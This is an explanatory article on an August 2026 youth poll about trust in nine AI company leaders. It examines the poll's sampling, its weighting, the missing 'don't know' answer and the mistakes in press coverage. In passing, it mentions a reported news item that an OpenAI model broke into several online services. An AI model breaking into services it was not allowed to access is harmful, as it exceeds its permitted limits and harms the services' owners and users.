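# The August 2026 CNBC/Generation Lab survey on young Americans' trust in AI leaders

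## Who ran the survey, and whom and what did it ask?

The polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 at the start of August 2026, and CNBC, an American business news network, published the results on 13 August. Much of the survey dealt with the economy and politics, but some questions were about artificial intelligence (AI). Respondents said whether they trusted each of nine named leaders of large technology companies to act responsibly on AI. A majority said they did not for every leader, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir. Of all respondents, 45% expected AI to hurt their careers, and only 8% thought AI should not be regulated.

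Technology sites repeated these figures within days, mostly without the rest of the poll. The value of the figures depends partly on how the pollster finds its respondents and what else it asked them.

### CNBC and Generation Lab

CNBC covers financial markets and business for an audience of mostly investors. Generation Lab is a research company in Washington, D.C., that studies young people and sells polling about them to news organisations, companies and governments. CNBC's hosts sometimes invite its co-founder and chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, on air to explain what young people think, according to Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young*. The two companies are separate, although Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, refers to "CNBC's Generation Labs". Generation Lab also polls for the news site Axios, which it names in its publicity text alongside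 Stanford University, Walmart and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Generation Lab started with college students. On a 2020 web page, it described a database of students built from a list of every college in the country, and its method summary did not mention young people outside college. By 2023 it was recruiting people aged 13 to 34 of all backgrounds. The change matters because a poll of students could not represent a whole generation's views on jobs and technology.

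CNBC and Generation Lab have polled 18- to 34-year-olds together since at least October 2023, when they surveyed 1,039 people for "Youth & Money in the USA". They surveyed 1,013 people for a second round under the same title in January 2024, and 1,033 for a third, "Youth & Current Affairs in the USA", in April and May 2024. Each round covered a wide range of topics. The January 2024 questions included retirement saving, side jobs, tipping, restaurant meals and the presidential election.

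AI came up in two of those three waves, when respondents were less negative about it. CNBC's *More than half of young Americans believe in building wealth* (2023), which announced the first set of results, listed AI in the workplace as affecting young people "in a positive way": 20% said it was influencing their work "somewhat positively", and 40% said it "helps a bit". Half a year later, Gates (2024), in *Youth & Current Affairs in the USA*, described answers to a question about AI and employment as mixed, with most respondents expecting no big effect on their own work. By August 2026, 45% expected AI to damage their careers and 10% expected it to help.

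The three results may reflect a collapse in optimism, but Generation Lab asked about something slightly different each time, first respondents' current work, then employment, then their careers. Measuring change requires repeating the same question with the same answer options, so the results are consistent with worsening opinion but don't show the size of any decline.

### The sample and the margin of error

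Respondents answered the survey in early August 2026. Denver7, a Colorado television station that covered the results later that month, gave the date only as "earlier this month". The survey had 1,088 respondents, slightly more than each of the three earlier waves, and a stated margin of error of plus or minus 2.97 percentage points.

A margin of error is the range within which a result would fall 95 times in 100 if random sampling were the only source of error. Suppose that exactly half of all young Americans believe the economy will get worse. If a pollster repeatedly drew random samples of 1,088 of them, about 95 of every 100 samples would give a figure between 47% and 53%. A confusing question or a sample that misses some kinds of people can push a result off by far more than three points, and the margin doesn't account for either. The margin also applies only to the full sample. The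 range is wider for any smaller group within it, such as women or people without a degree.

If Generation Lab still works as it did three years earlier, it did not draw its respondents at random from the whole population. In *Youth & Money in the USA* (2023), its account of the first wave, the firm said that it uses a non-probability panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. Nobody knows what chance any given young American had of being in that pool. In a probability panel, that chance is known because the pollster picks people at random from a list such as all home addresses. Generation Lab recruits through online advertising, sends each survey out by email and text message, and pays those who complete it. A margin of error assumes random selection, so 2.97 points is best read as the least uncertainty the results could have.

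Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and race. If women were half of the population but 60% of respondents, each woman's answers would count a little less and each man's a little more, so that the two groups carried equal weight. Generation Lab said in 2023 that it typically weights by age, gender, race and voting behaviour, using Census Bureau population figures. Weighting can correct imbalances in traits the pollster has measured, but it helps much less when people who join survey panels differ in outlook from people of the same age, sex and race who do not.

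### The questions on the economy and politics

When CNBC published the survey, its headline was about democratic socialism rather than AI, and said that half of those aged 18 to 34 view it positively. That slightly overstates the result. The share with a favourable or very favourable view was 46%, and adding the whole margin of error brings it to just under 49%. Only 23% had an unfavourable view, so favourable views still clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones, by two to one. The remaining 31% were neither favourable nor unfavourable.

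Democratic socialism was in the news that summer. Candidates who call themselves democratic socialists had just won several Democratic primaries. In June, Melat Kiros beat Diana DeGette, a sitting member of Congress, in Colorado. In the week of publication, another democratic socialist, Francesca Hong, lost the primary for governor of Wisconsin by 3,796 votes out of more than 792,000, Walker (2026) reported in *Poll Demonstrates Nearly Half of Young Americans Back Democratic Socialism* for the news site Truthout. The label has been less popular among Democrats of all ages. In January 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about one in three Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents had a positive view of a political leader who identifies as a democratic socialist. Pew asked about a politician and CNBC asked about an idea, so the gap between the two figures cannot be attributed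 entirely to age.

According to Walker, who gives the fullest breakdown, 78% of respondents called the US economy "bad" or "very bad" or said it "couldn't be worse", 17% called it "pretty good", and 5% chose "great" or "couldn't be better". When asked where the economy was heading, 50% expected it to get worse and 22% to get better.

The 78% who rated the economy negatively chose from a scale with three negative and three positive answers. The published shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middle answer such as "fair". Respondents who thought the economy was so-so therefore had to pick a side, and some may have chosen a negative answer because "pretty good" sounded too positive. In the January 2024 wave, about half of respondents thought the economy was in decent shape, according to the summary in Generation Lab's *Youth & Money in the USA* (2024). In August 2026, only 22% chose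 any of the positive answers. A different set of answers could explain some of that drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

A second Generation Lab poll, released on the same day, is easy to confuse with this one. It covered the same age group and had almost the same number of respondents (1,075), but the client was Axios and the fieldwork ran from 29 July to 4 August. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports that 48% of those respondents rated the national economy as "poor". This does not conflict with the CNBC survey's headline figure of 78%, which adds up three negative answers instead of counting one. The difference shows how far a headline percentage depends on the answers that a pollster offers.

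The Axios poll's findings on politics are consistent with CNBC's. According to Talev, 68% of respondents viewed socialism positively or neutrally, and 47% viewed capitalism that way. Beschloss doubted that this reflected much thought about economic systems, and suggested that young people may see socialism as a radical way "to shake things up". He also described them as "thumbs-down on everything", including the president, the economy and both political parties.

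That remark bears on the AI results too. People who think the economy is bad and expect it to get worse are unlikely to think well of the heads of some of the world's richest companies, whatever those companies do with AI. The order of the questions could add to the effect. Someone who has just called the economy "very bad" may answer the next question in the same mood, which is why pollsters often shuffle their questions.

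Generation Lab also asked about prediction markets, sites such as Kalshi where people bet money on the outcome of events. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that just 26% of respondents had *not* traded on one in the previous 30 days. It is far more likely that the "not" is a mistake and 26% is the share who had, because the figure as printed would mean that about three in four young Americans had traded within a month.

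### The AI questions and the nine leaders

The AI part of the survey covered how respondents expected AI to affect their careers, who should set rules for AI, and whether data centre construction should slow down or speed up (data centres are the warehouses of computers that run AI systems). It also included the question about the nine leaders.

| Leader | Post | The company's part in AI |
|---|---|---|
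| Alex Karp | Chief executive of Palantir | Sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and businesses, including targeting and intelligence systems for the US military |
| Peter Thiel | Chairman of Palantir | The same company; Thiel earlier ran the payments firm PayPal |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Alphabet, the parent of Google | Develops the Gemini models, puts AI summaries above search results and rents out computing power |
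| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Develops the Claude models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Develops ChatGPT |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram | Develops its own AI models and spends billions on data centres |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Designs most of the chips on which AI systems run |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX | Owns xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok |
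| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Sells the Copilot assistant and rents computing power to AI developers |

Headlines about the survey refer to "tech CEOs", which is accurate for eight of the nine people. The exception is Thiel, who is chairman of Palantir, the only company with two people on the list. A student may use ChatGPT or Gemini every day, but Palantir's main customers are institutions. Most people who know the company know it from the news. According to TechSpot, that news has been about Palantir helping US immigration authorities find people to deport, supplying the Pentagon, and providing technology to Israel during the war in Gaza. A respondent with a view of Karp or Thiel could easily have been judging those contracts, or Thiel's politics, rather than anything specific to AI.

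The others also differ from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI exist to build AI models, while Nvidia mostly sells the equipment. Musk and Zuckerberg were famous for other things long before either had an AI product, and both control a large social network. Respondents judging whether each leader would "act responsibly on AI" were therefore judging different things, such as whether Altman will release a dangerous model or what Huang will agree to sell and to whom.

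The wording did not separate these. As Wilkins quotes it, the question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and CNBC reported two answers for each name, "trust" and "don't trust". For each of the nine leaders, the two published shares add up to 100%, so they include any respondent who had never heard of the person. On democratic socialism, by contrast, nearly a third of the sample was on neither side.

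## How many respondents distrusted each of the nine leaders?

Most outlets reported either the trust share or the distrust share for each leader, but not both, when covering the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" TechSpot listed the trust shares of eight leaders, and Wilkins mostly listed distrust shares. The 65% for Nadella comes from TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, and the 76% for Amodei from Enterprise DNA's *Young Workers Distrust AI Leaders*, a blog post by a company that sells AI training to businesses. The table combines the trust and distrust shares.

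| Leader | Trust | Don't trust | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | 35% | 65% | Press reports of both |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 31% | 69% | Press reports of both |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, xAI) | 30% | 70% | Press reports of both |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 29% | 71% | Press reports of both |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | 26–29% | 71–74% | Range inferred from Huang's rank; "don't trust" by subtraction |
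| Sundar Pichai (Alphabet) | 26% | 74% | Press report of "trust"; "don't trust" by subtraction |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 24% | 76% | Press report of "trust"; company blog for "don't trust" |
| Peter Thiel (Palantir) | 21% | 79% | Press reports of both |
| Alex Karp (Palantir) | 19% | 81% | Press reports of both |

TechSpot gave no share for Huang but ranked him between Zuckerberg and Pichai, so his trust share must lie between theirs. All of these figures come from CNBC's publication of 13 August, so agreement between two outlets is evidence only that they copied the figures correctly.

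Only 16 points separate Nadella, trusted by about one respondent in three, from Karp, trusted by about one in five. No leader reached 36% trust. Nadella is four points ahead of Altman, the widest gap between adjacent leaders in the table. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are within two points of one another, too close to rank confidently. The two Palantir executives, Thiel and Karp, are at the bottom, with Thiel three points below Amodei.

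The trust shares add up to between 241 and 244 percent, depending on Huang's exact figure. If every respondent rated every name, the average respondent trusted about 2.4 of the nine leaders. Most young Americans may trust two or three of these people and reject the others, or a minority may trust nearly all of them while a large group trusts none. In the second case, the answers would reflect a general attitude to technology executives, and the differences between individual leaders would matter less. The press reports don't include how many names each respondent trusted, which would be needed to tell these cases apart.

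### Why the shares add up to 100%

Outlets published both the trust and distrust shares for seven of the leaders, and each pair adds up to 100%. Because the figures are rounded to whole numbers, up to about 1% of respondents could have given a third answer, such as "don't know", without changing that total. It seems unlikely that so few young Americans were unsure about the chairman of Palantir.

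The question about the leaders was the only AI question in the survey that divided the whole sample in two. When asked about AI's effect on their careers, 45% of respondents predicted neither harm nor help. TechRadar reports that 60% wanted data centre construction to slow down and 15% wanted it to speed up, which leaves 25% who chose neither.

Generation Lab sometimes lets respondents say they are unsure when it asks about public figures. In a February 2026 poll with 650 responses, The Generation Lab (2026) asked for opinions of politicians including JD Vance, Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz. It offered four answers from "Very Favorable" to "Very Unfavorable", plus "Not Sure", and published the "Not Sure" shares with the other results.

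There are two likely explanations for why the August survey's results don't include a "don't know" answer. Generation Lab may have offered only "trust" and "don't trust", so everyone who answered had to pick one. Or it may have also offered "don't know", and somebody removed those answers before publication and recalculated the other two shares to add up to 100%. The first explanation is simpler, but the published shares would look the same either way, and they don't show how many respondents had no opinion of a leader.

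A third possibility is that respondents ticked only the names they trusted, and the pollster counted every unticked name as "don't trust". The wording "Who do you trust" would suit such a list. But this is less likely because Wilkins describes respondents as "choosing" the answer "don't trust", and TechRadar writes that the pollster asked about each of the nine leaders.

### Where the outlets disagree

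The sources disagree most about Altman. Gizmodo reported that "about 75%" of respondents distrusted him, while Wilkins reported 69% and TechRadar about 70%. TechSpot reported that 31% trusted him, which also implies 69% distrust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) also gave roughly 70% for Altman, and the same for Zuckerberg.

Gizmodo's figure of 75% for Altman is almost certainly a mistake. Gizmodo gave seven of the nine leaders a share of about 65%, 70% or 75%, and the other six shares match the table's figures rounded to the nearest five. Altman's 69% should therefore have become 70%. (Gizmodo left Thiel's 79% and Karp's 81% unrounded.) The 75% figure puts Altman level with Pichai and Amodei, when he was in fact the second most trusted person on the list, seven points ahead of Amodei.

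The same rounding narrows the range for Huang, whose distrust share Gizmodo and TechRadar both put at about 70%. A share of 73% or 74% would have rounded to 75%, and his place in TechSpot's ranking rules out anything below 71%. His distrust share was therefore probably 71% or 72%, and his trust share 28% or 29%. This assumes that the outlets rounded his figure correctly, but Gizmodo rounded Altman's incorrectly.

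Sources differ on whether 75% or 76% of respondents distrusted Amodei. TechRadar printed 75%, and Lahiri (2026) wrote "around 75%" in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, an article for the broadcaster Euronews. The News International gave 75% in its headline but "more than three in four" in its first sentence, which implies a figure above 75%. TechSpot reported that 24% trusted him, which puts the distrust figure at 76%.

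TechRadar and Lahiri also gave Pichai the same figure as Amodei. TechSpot reported that 26% trusted Pichai, two points more than Amodei, so 74% distrusted him. A gap that small may be due to chance, but the press reports show a tie only because they rounded the figures.

### Claims that the figures do not support

Enterprise DNA incorrectly wrote that Nadella was the only executive in the survey with "net positive trust". Net trust is the share who trust someone minus the share who do not, which for Nadella is 35 minus 65, or minus 30 points. His score was the least negative of the nine, and Karp's was the most negative, at minus 62. In the same post, Enterprise DNA correctly reported Nadella's 35% and that a majority answered no for every leader, which contradicts its claim.

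Enterprise DNA also reported that "81% of young Americans distrust AI executives", but that figure is for Karp alone. The average distrust share across the nine leaders is about 73%, and Nadella's is 65%.

The survey found that no leader had the trust of a majority of respondents. Wilkins stated that the "vast majority" of participants did not trust "any of the nine figures". Read literally, this means that most respondents rejected all nine, which the published shares cannot show. Anyone who rejected all nine also rejected Nadella, so at most 65% did so. The true share could be much lower, because the people who trusted Nadella may not be the same people who trusted Musk or Huang.

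Wilkins also suggests that data centres are less unpopular than the executives who pay for them, since only 60% of respondents wanted construction to slow down. Wilkins concedes that the different questions make a direct comparison difficult, but they make it too difficult to support the claim. A quarter of respondents took neither side on data centres, while the published results on the leaders put everyone on one side or the other. Among those who took a side on data centres, 80% (60 out of 75) wanted construction to slow down, which is about as lopsided as the results for Thiel and Karp. Wanting slower construction and distrusting a person are also different attitudes, but these results are no reason to think that the executives are more unpopular than data centres.

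Two outlets made comparisons for which the survey has no data. TechSpot wrote that the poll confirmed that distrust of chief executives over AI is "especially true among younger people", but Generation Lab questioned nobody over 34, so its results cannot show whether older Americans are more or less trusting. TechRadar described young Americans as "increasingly distrustful" of AI and its executives. That may be right, but TechRadar cited no earlier figure that would show an increase.

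Readers could also easily miss that all the respondents were aged 18 to 34. Lahiri describes the sample only as "1,088 respondents" and never gives their age range. The headline in The News International also omits it, although the article's first sentence refers to "young Americans".

### Results by party, sex and education

The press reports give the trust shares only for the whole sample, with no breakdown by party, sex, education, race or age within the 18-to-34 range.

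This matters most for leaders with a strong political profile, such as Musk and Thiel, who have both been prominent backers of Republican candidates. Suppose a sample were half Democrats and half Republicans. A trust share of 30% could then mean 30% in both parties, or 10% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans. In the second case, "young Americans distrust him" would be a poor summary of a partisan split. Musk's 30% and Altman's 31% are almost identical, but they could come from quite different groups.

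## What does "don't trust" mean for leaders many people do not know?

The survey's published results have no "don't know" share for people who have never heard of Dario Amodei and so can't judge whether he acts responsibly on AI. The 76% counted as distrusting him could therefore include both people who have read about him and disapprove and people who didn't recognize his name and picked the cautious answer. The size of each group depends on how many people know who he is.

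### How well Americans know the leaders

The polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 US adults for their opinions of technology executives on 21–23 April 2026, a little over three months before the CNBC survey. It listed each executive's company in brackets after their name, as in "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)". Respondents could choose one of four favourable or unfavourable answers, choose neither, or say they weren't familiar with the person. Verasight reported the results separately for each executive, in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

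| Answer | Amodei | Altman | Huang | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not familiar with this person | 50.2% | 30.6% | 44.7% | 2.4% |
| Neither favourable nor unfavourable | 24.0% | 23.9% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Very favourable | 4.7% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| Somewhat favourable | 7.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% | 17.3% |
| Somewhat unfavourable | 6.6% | 11.2% | 6.3% | 12.4% |
| Very unfavourable | 6.7% | 16.6% | 5.6% | 34.9% |
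| *All favourable* | 12.5% | 17.7% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| *All unfavourable* | 13.3% | 27.8% | 11.9% | 47.3% |
| *Unfavourable, among those with an opinion* | 52% | 61% | 40% | 58% |

About three in four adults had no opinion of Amodei, 70% had none of Huang, 55% had none of Altman, and only 19% had none of Musk. When "trust" and "don't trust" are the only answers, people with no opinion still have to choose one.

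Even fewer people may know of Amodei than Verasight's figures suggest. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters, of whom 47% had heard of Anthropic and 54% of Nvidia. A month later, 50% of Verasight's respondents implied that they knew of Amodei, and 55% that they knew of Huang. It would be odd if more people knew of a company's chief executive than had heard of the company. Awareness of Anthropic may have grown between the surveys, since it was in the news that spring, but some of Verasight's respondents probably chose the neutral answer for a name they didn't know.

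Recognition also depends on how a pollster asks. Verasight's figures imply that 69% of adults knew of Altman. The polling company YouGov puts his "fame" at 46% in an undated figure on its home page. YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* defines fame as the share of people who have heard of him. Verasight's survey showed "OpenAI" beside his name, which may have helped some respondents recognize him. The reputation research firm Caliber set a harder test by asking Americans to match technology companies with their founders or chief executives. In most cases fewer than half could, and Caliber's *Big Tech CEOs* lists only two exceptions, Musk and Zuckerberg.

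None of these figures is for 18- to 34-year-olds, and the evidence on whether young people know the leaders better or worse than older people do is mixed. Alvarez and colleagues found that voters aged 18 to 30 were more likely than those over 65 to have heard of the AI companies, by 13 points for OpenAI and 29 points for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But young people are less likely to have an opinion of famous businesspeople. YouGov's *Billionaires* (2026), a March poll of 1,097 adult citizens, found that 19% of those aged 18 to 29 answered "don't know" about Musk, compared with 10% of all respondents. The figures for Zuckerberg were 21% and 14%.

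Nearly all of those young people must have heard of Musk but had no opinion of him, or didn't want to give one. The same difference appears in polls of adults of all ages. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) found that only 6% of adults had never heard of Zuckerberg, but 18% chose "don't know/no opinion" about him in a January 2026 poll for the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026). Some pollsters separate the two groups, as in Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which includes both "heard of, no opinion" and "never heard of" as answers.

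### Where people go when there is no "don't know"

The best way to measure the effect of leaving out "don't know" would be to split one sample at random and offer that answer to only half of it. Comparing separate polls is less precise because their dates and respondents also differ, but the results for Altman are suggestive. Tech Oversight Project's *National Survey Results* (2025) reports a June 2025 poll that offered 541 registered voters four favourable or unfavourable answers and "not sure", with no neutral option. In that poll, 14% viewed Altman favourably, 50% viewed him unfavourably and 36% were not sure.

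Verasight, which did offer a middle answer, found 18% favourable and 28% unfavourable. The share who were "not sure" in the first poll is close to the 31% who didn't know Altman in the second. Many people who would have called themselves neutral seem to have chosen "unfavourable" when they had no middle answer, and hardly any seem to have chosen "favourable". Some of the gap must come from other differences between the polls. For example, voters in the 2025 poll rated four other technology executives, most of them badly, just before they rated Altman.

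The CNBC and YouGov surveys can be compared more closely for Musk and Zuckerberg, because YouGov published results for young adults. The last column of this table assumes that everyone who told YouGov "don't know" would have said "don't trust" in the CNBC survey.

| | Favourable, ages 18–29 (YouGov) | Unfavourable | Don't know | CNBC: trust | CNBC: don't trust | Unfavourable plus don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
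| Musk | 27% | 54% | 19% | 30% | 70% | 73% |
| Zuckerberg | 30% | 48% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 69% |

The match is within three points for both men, as one would expect if almost everybody without an opinion chose "don't trust". But YouGov's figures rest on about 265 young people, so they could be off by six points or more. A simpler explanation is that, for these two leaders, "don't trust" may mostly mean ordinary dislike. When Pew Research Center polled a randomly recruited panel in early 2025, 67% of adults under 30 had an unfavourable view of Musk and 70% of Zuckerberg. Those figures are almost the same as the CNBC survey's, even though they don't include people without an opinion.

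Alvarez and colleagues tested whether people pretend to know things when polled by adding an invented company, Moros, to their list of real ones. Only 1.8% of voters claimed to have heard of it, and the youngest group was about three points more likely to do so than the oldest. That is reassuring about polls in which people tick the names they know, because they can easily leave a box empty. It doesn't show how the same voters would have answered if asked whether they trusted the head of Moros, with "trust" and "don't trust" as the only options.

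Many people can choose "not sure" when a question about trust offers that answer. The June 2025 poll for Tech Oversight Project asked voters whom they trusted most to make decisions about technology policy, including AI. Only 7% chose big tech executives, while 41% weren't sure, more than chose either the federal government or the states.

### Amodei and Altman

The lack of a "don't know" answer matters most when comparing Amodei with Altman. In Verasight's survey, 52% of adults with an opinion of Amodei viewed him unfavourably, against 61% for Altman. Roughly 500 people had an opinion of Amodei and 900 of Altman, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet in the CNBC survey, the share who distrusted Amodei was seven points higher than the share who distrusted Altman.

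Unfamiliarity could explain the reversal. Suppose that Verasight's figures also held for the CNBC respondents, and that everyone who viewed Amodei favourably said "trust" and everyone who viewed him unfavourably said "don't trust". People who disliked him would then account for only 13 points of his 76% "don't trust" share. The other 63 would come from people who had no opinion of him or had never heard of him, about 85% of whom would have said "don't trust". The same calculation gives about 85% for Huang and 76% for Altman. It doesn't work for Musk, because more adults liked him in April than young people trusted him in August, so these percentages are rough.

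A simpler example looks only at people who don't know Amodei at all. Assume that this was 50% of respondents, and that 90% of them chose "don't trust". They would contribute 45 points to his distrust share. The remaining 31 points have to come from the half of the sample who do know him, which means that 62% of that half distrust him (31 out of 50). In general, if *u* is the share who don't know a leader, *p* the share of those people who say "don't trust", and *D* the leader's distrust share, then distrust among people who know the leader is

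(*D* − *u* × *p*) ÷ (1 − *u*).

The next table applies this formula to all four leaders, using Verasight's figures for the share of adults who don't know them and three assumed values of *p*.

| Leader | Distrust share in the survey | Distrust among those who know the leader, if *p* = 75% | If *p* = 90% | If *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 76% | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| Altman | 69% | 66% | 60% | 55% |
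| Huang | 71–72% | 68–70% | 56–57% | 48–49% |
| Musk | 70% | 70% | 70% | 69% |

Musk's figure hardly changes, because nearly everyone knows him. Amodei's falls by 25 points between the first assumption and the last. If 75% of the people who don't know a leader say "don't trust", Amodei is the most distrusted of the four. At 90% his figure is only two points higher than Altman's, and above about 94% it is lower. So we can't tell from the survey which of the two young people trust more when they know both.

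All of this assumes that the totals include people without an opinion. If Generation Lab instead removed "don't know" answers before publication, its distrust shares should resemble Verasight's figures for people with an opinion. They are fairly close for Altman, at 69% and 61%, but the gap is more than 30 points for Huang and 24 for Amodei, the two leaders the fewest people know. That pattern is easier to explain if respondents who didn't know them had to choose a side.

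There are other possible reasons for Amodei's low position. Verasight surveyed adults of all ages, and the young people who know Amodei may think less of him than older people do. Opinion could also have changed between April and August, although the bad news TechSpot recalled, that an OpenAI model had broken into several online services, would have hurt Altman more. Anthropic itself had a good reputation that spring, ranking 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible brands in a list Axios (2026) published in May. Favourability also differs from trust, because people can like an executive and still doubt that he or she would put safety ahead of profit.

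### Was Nadella well known?

Being unknown is not enough to make a leader distrusted. If it were, the least-known leaders would have the highest distrust shares, but Huang's is within about two points of Musk's even though almost half of adults don't know him.

Nadella, who had the lowest distrust share of the nine at 65%, could be another, though it is hard to tell how many people know him. In June 2020, a poll of 1,276 adults for Fortune (2020) gave him a net favourability of +41, tied with Apple's Tim Cook for the best score among the heads of the big technology companies. Zuckerberg had −14. Like net trust, net favourability doesn't show how many people have no opinion. A score of +41 could mean that 70% liked Nadella and 29% didn't, or that 45% liked him, 4% didn't, and about half didn't know who he was. Caliber's matching test suggests the second, since Musk and Zuckerberg were the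 only executives a majority could identify.

If many respondents didn't know Nadella, Microsoft's reputation may explain why they judged him more favourably than Amodei. At least 92% of the voters whom Alvarez and colleagues surveyed had heard of Microsoft, about twice as many as had heard of Anthropic, and 75% of adults viewed it favourably in the 2020 poll. Respondents who saw or remembered the company's name may have given its chief executive the benefit of the doubt.

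Pichai's rating doesn't fit this explanation well. Voters know Google at least as well as Microsoft, and its parent company Alphabet was just as popular in 2020, at 76%. But only 26% of the CNBC survey's respondents trusted Pichai, nine points fewer than trusted Nadella. In the June 2025 poll for Tech Oversight Project, 55% of voters already viewed Pichai unfavourably, while 17% viewed him favourably and 28% weren't sure. Running a familiar company evidently doesn't guarantee that a chief executive is trusted, so Nadella's lead may reflect what respondents think of him or of how Microsoft behaves.

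### Distrusting a stranger

Answers from respondents who didn't know a leader's name should still count. The CNBC survey asked whom respondents trusted to act responsibly with a powerful technology. It is reasonable not to trust someone you have never heard of, just as a parent can sincerely refuse to leave a child with a stranger without accusing the stranger of anything. "Don't trust" is the closest available way to say so.

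If respondents assumed that the people on the list were rich technology executives, they could also have judged them by their opinion of that group. In YouGov's poll on billionaires, 51% said billionaires are less likely than other Americans to behave ethically, and only 6% said more likely. Seven in ten Americans think big tech companies and their chief executives have too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 technology companies, paid for the second poll and has an interest in the result, but the finding is consistent with YouGov's.

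Still, most people don't judge a particular billionaire by their low opinion of billionaires in general if they can answer "don't know." In the same YouGov poll, 60% gave that answer about Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, and 62% about the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. If the August survey had offered a similar option, many respondents would probably have chosen it for Amodei.

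Only 24% of young Americans said they trust Amodei on AI, which is low whether the rest disapprove of him or have never heard of him. The figure may even overstate trust in him, since it is about twice the share of adults who viewed him favourably in April. But the survey can't support the claim that the other 76% have looked at his conduct and found it irresponsible. Asking about AI leaders as a group would avoid the problem of unfamiliar names, but it wouldn't show how trust differs between leaders.

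People who distrust a leader they don't know may come to trust that leader as they learn more, or they may become more distrustful. About seven in ten young people don't trust either Musk or Zuckerberg, the two leaders Americans know best.

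## How accurately does the sample represent young Americans?

The survey uses 1,088 respondents to represent the tens of millions of Americans aged 18 to 34. How well they represent that group depends on how Generation Lab recruited them and adjusted the results.

### Recruitment and weighting

The most detailed public account of the method seems to be in Generation Lab's *Youth & Money in the USA* (2023), which is almost three years older than the survey, so some details may have changed by August 2026. Gates describes the method in only two lines in the report on the 2024 wave. *Protect Democracy United* (2026), a report by the youth advocacy group Voters of Tomorrow on another Generation Lab poll, mentions weighting but not the traits used.

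Generation Lab starts by drawing geographic areas at random, giving areas with more people a higher chance. An area with 200,000 young people, for example, is ten times as likely to be drawn as one with 20,000. But if the firm recruits the same number of people from each area it draws, a young person in the larger area is a tenth as likely to be recruited once their area is drawn, and the two effects cancel out. Generation Lab concludes that everyone has "the same probability of selection".

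That would be true if the firm then picked people at random within each area, but it recruits them through advertisements, and those who see one decide whether to sign up. A young person who is rarely online or ignores ads for paid surveys is unlikely to join, wherever they live.

The advertising platform also influences who joins. According to Generation Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page for panel members, the firm uses "almost no targeting beyond location" to reduce bias. But when an advertiser doesn't choose who sees its ads, the platform's software does, and it favours people likely to click.

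Even advertisers who choose whom to target may not get the people they want. In *When Quotas Meet Algorithms* (2026), Weiss reports that Instagram ads brought far too many men into a German survey of 18- to 29-year-olds. Women should have made up 48% of the sample but were only 19% of the 919 respondents. Weiss spent more on ads aimed at women and eventually switched off those aimed at men, which slowed recruitment without bringing in more women. The sample also had too many supporters of the radical-right party AfD, and withdrawing the ad that had attracted the most AfD supporters didn't reduce their share.

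Generation Lab has more control than Weiss did, because it builds a panel first and then chooses whom to invite to each survey. People who click on an ad reach a private sign-up page whose address changes, so the link is hard to share. The firm verifies their phone numbers and email addresses, tracks their location, and identifies their devices to stop anyone from joining twice. It also compares the panel's age, sex, race and education with Census Bureau figures. For each survey, it divides the panel into groups and invites people at random from each. Respondents earn up to $5, and sometimes more, for a questionnaire that usually takes one to eight minutes.

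Generation Lab weights the sample by age, gender, race and voting behaviour, one trait at a time. It adjusts the weights until the age groups match the population, then does the same for gender. Because each adjustment can slightly disturb the earlier matches, it repeats the cycle until all four traits match at once.

Education is not on that list, although the firm monitors it in the panel. In Generation Lab's poll for Axios at about the same time, only 244 of the 1,075 respondents (23%) had no education beyond high school, according to Talev. That seems low for an age group that includes 18-year-olds who have just left school. If the CNBC sample was similar and the firm didn't weight by education, the results overrepresent people who had been to college.

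Party isn't on the list either. The Census Bureau asks people whether they voted but not whom they voted for, so its figures can be used to correct for too many voters in the sample but not for too many Democrats. That could particularly affect the results on Musk and Thiel.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The stated margin of 2.97 points comes from the formula for a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally:

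1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,088) = 0.0297, or 2.97 points.

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split (0.5 × 0.5), which is when results vary most from sample to sample. Dividing it by the number of respondents and taking the square root gives the standard error, a measure of how far a sample's result typically falls from the true figure. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The margin of error is smaller for lopsided results, such as 2.3 points for the 19% who trusted Karp.

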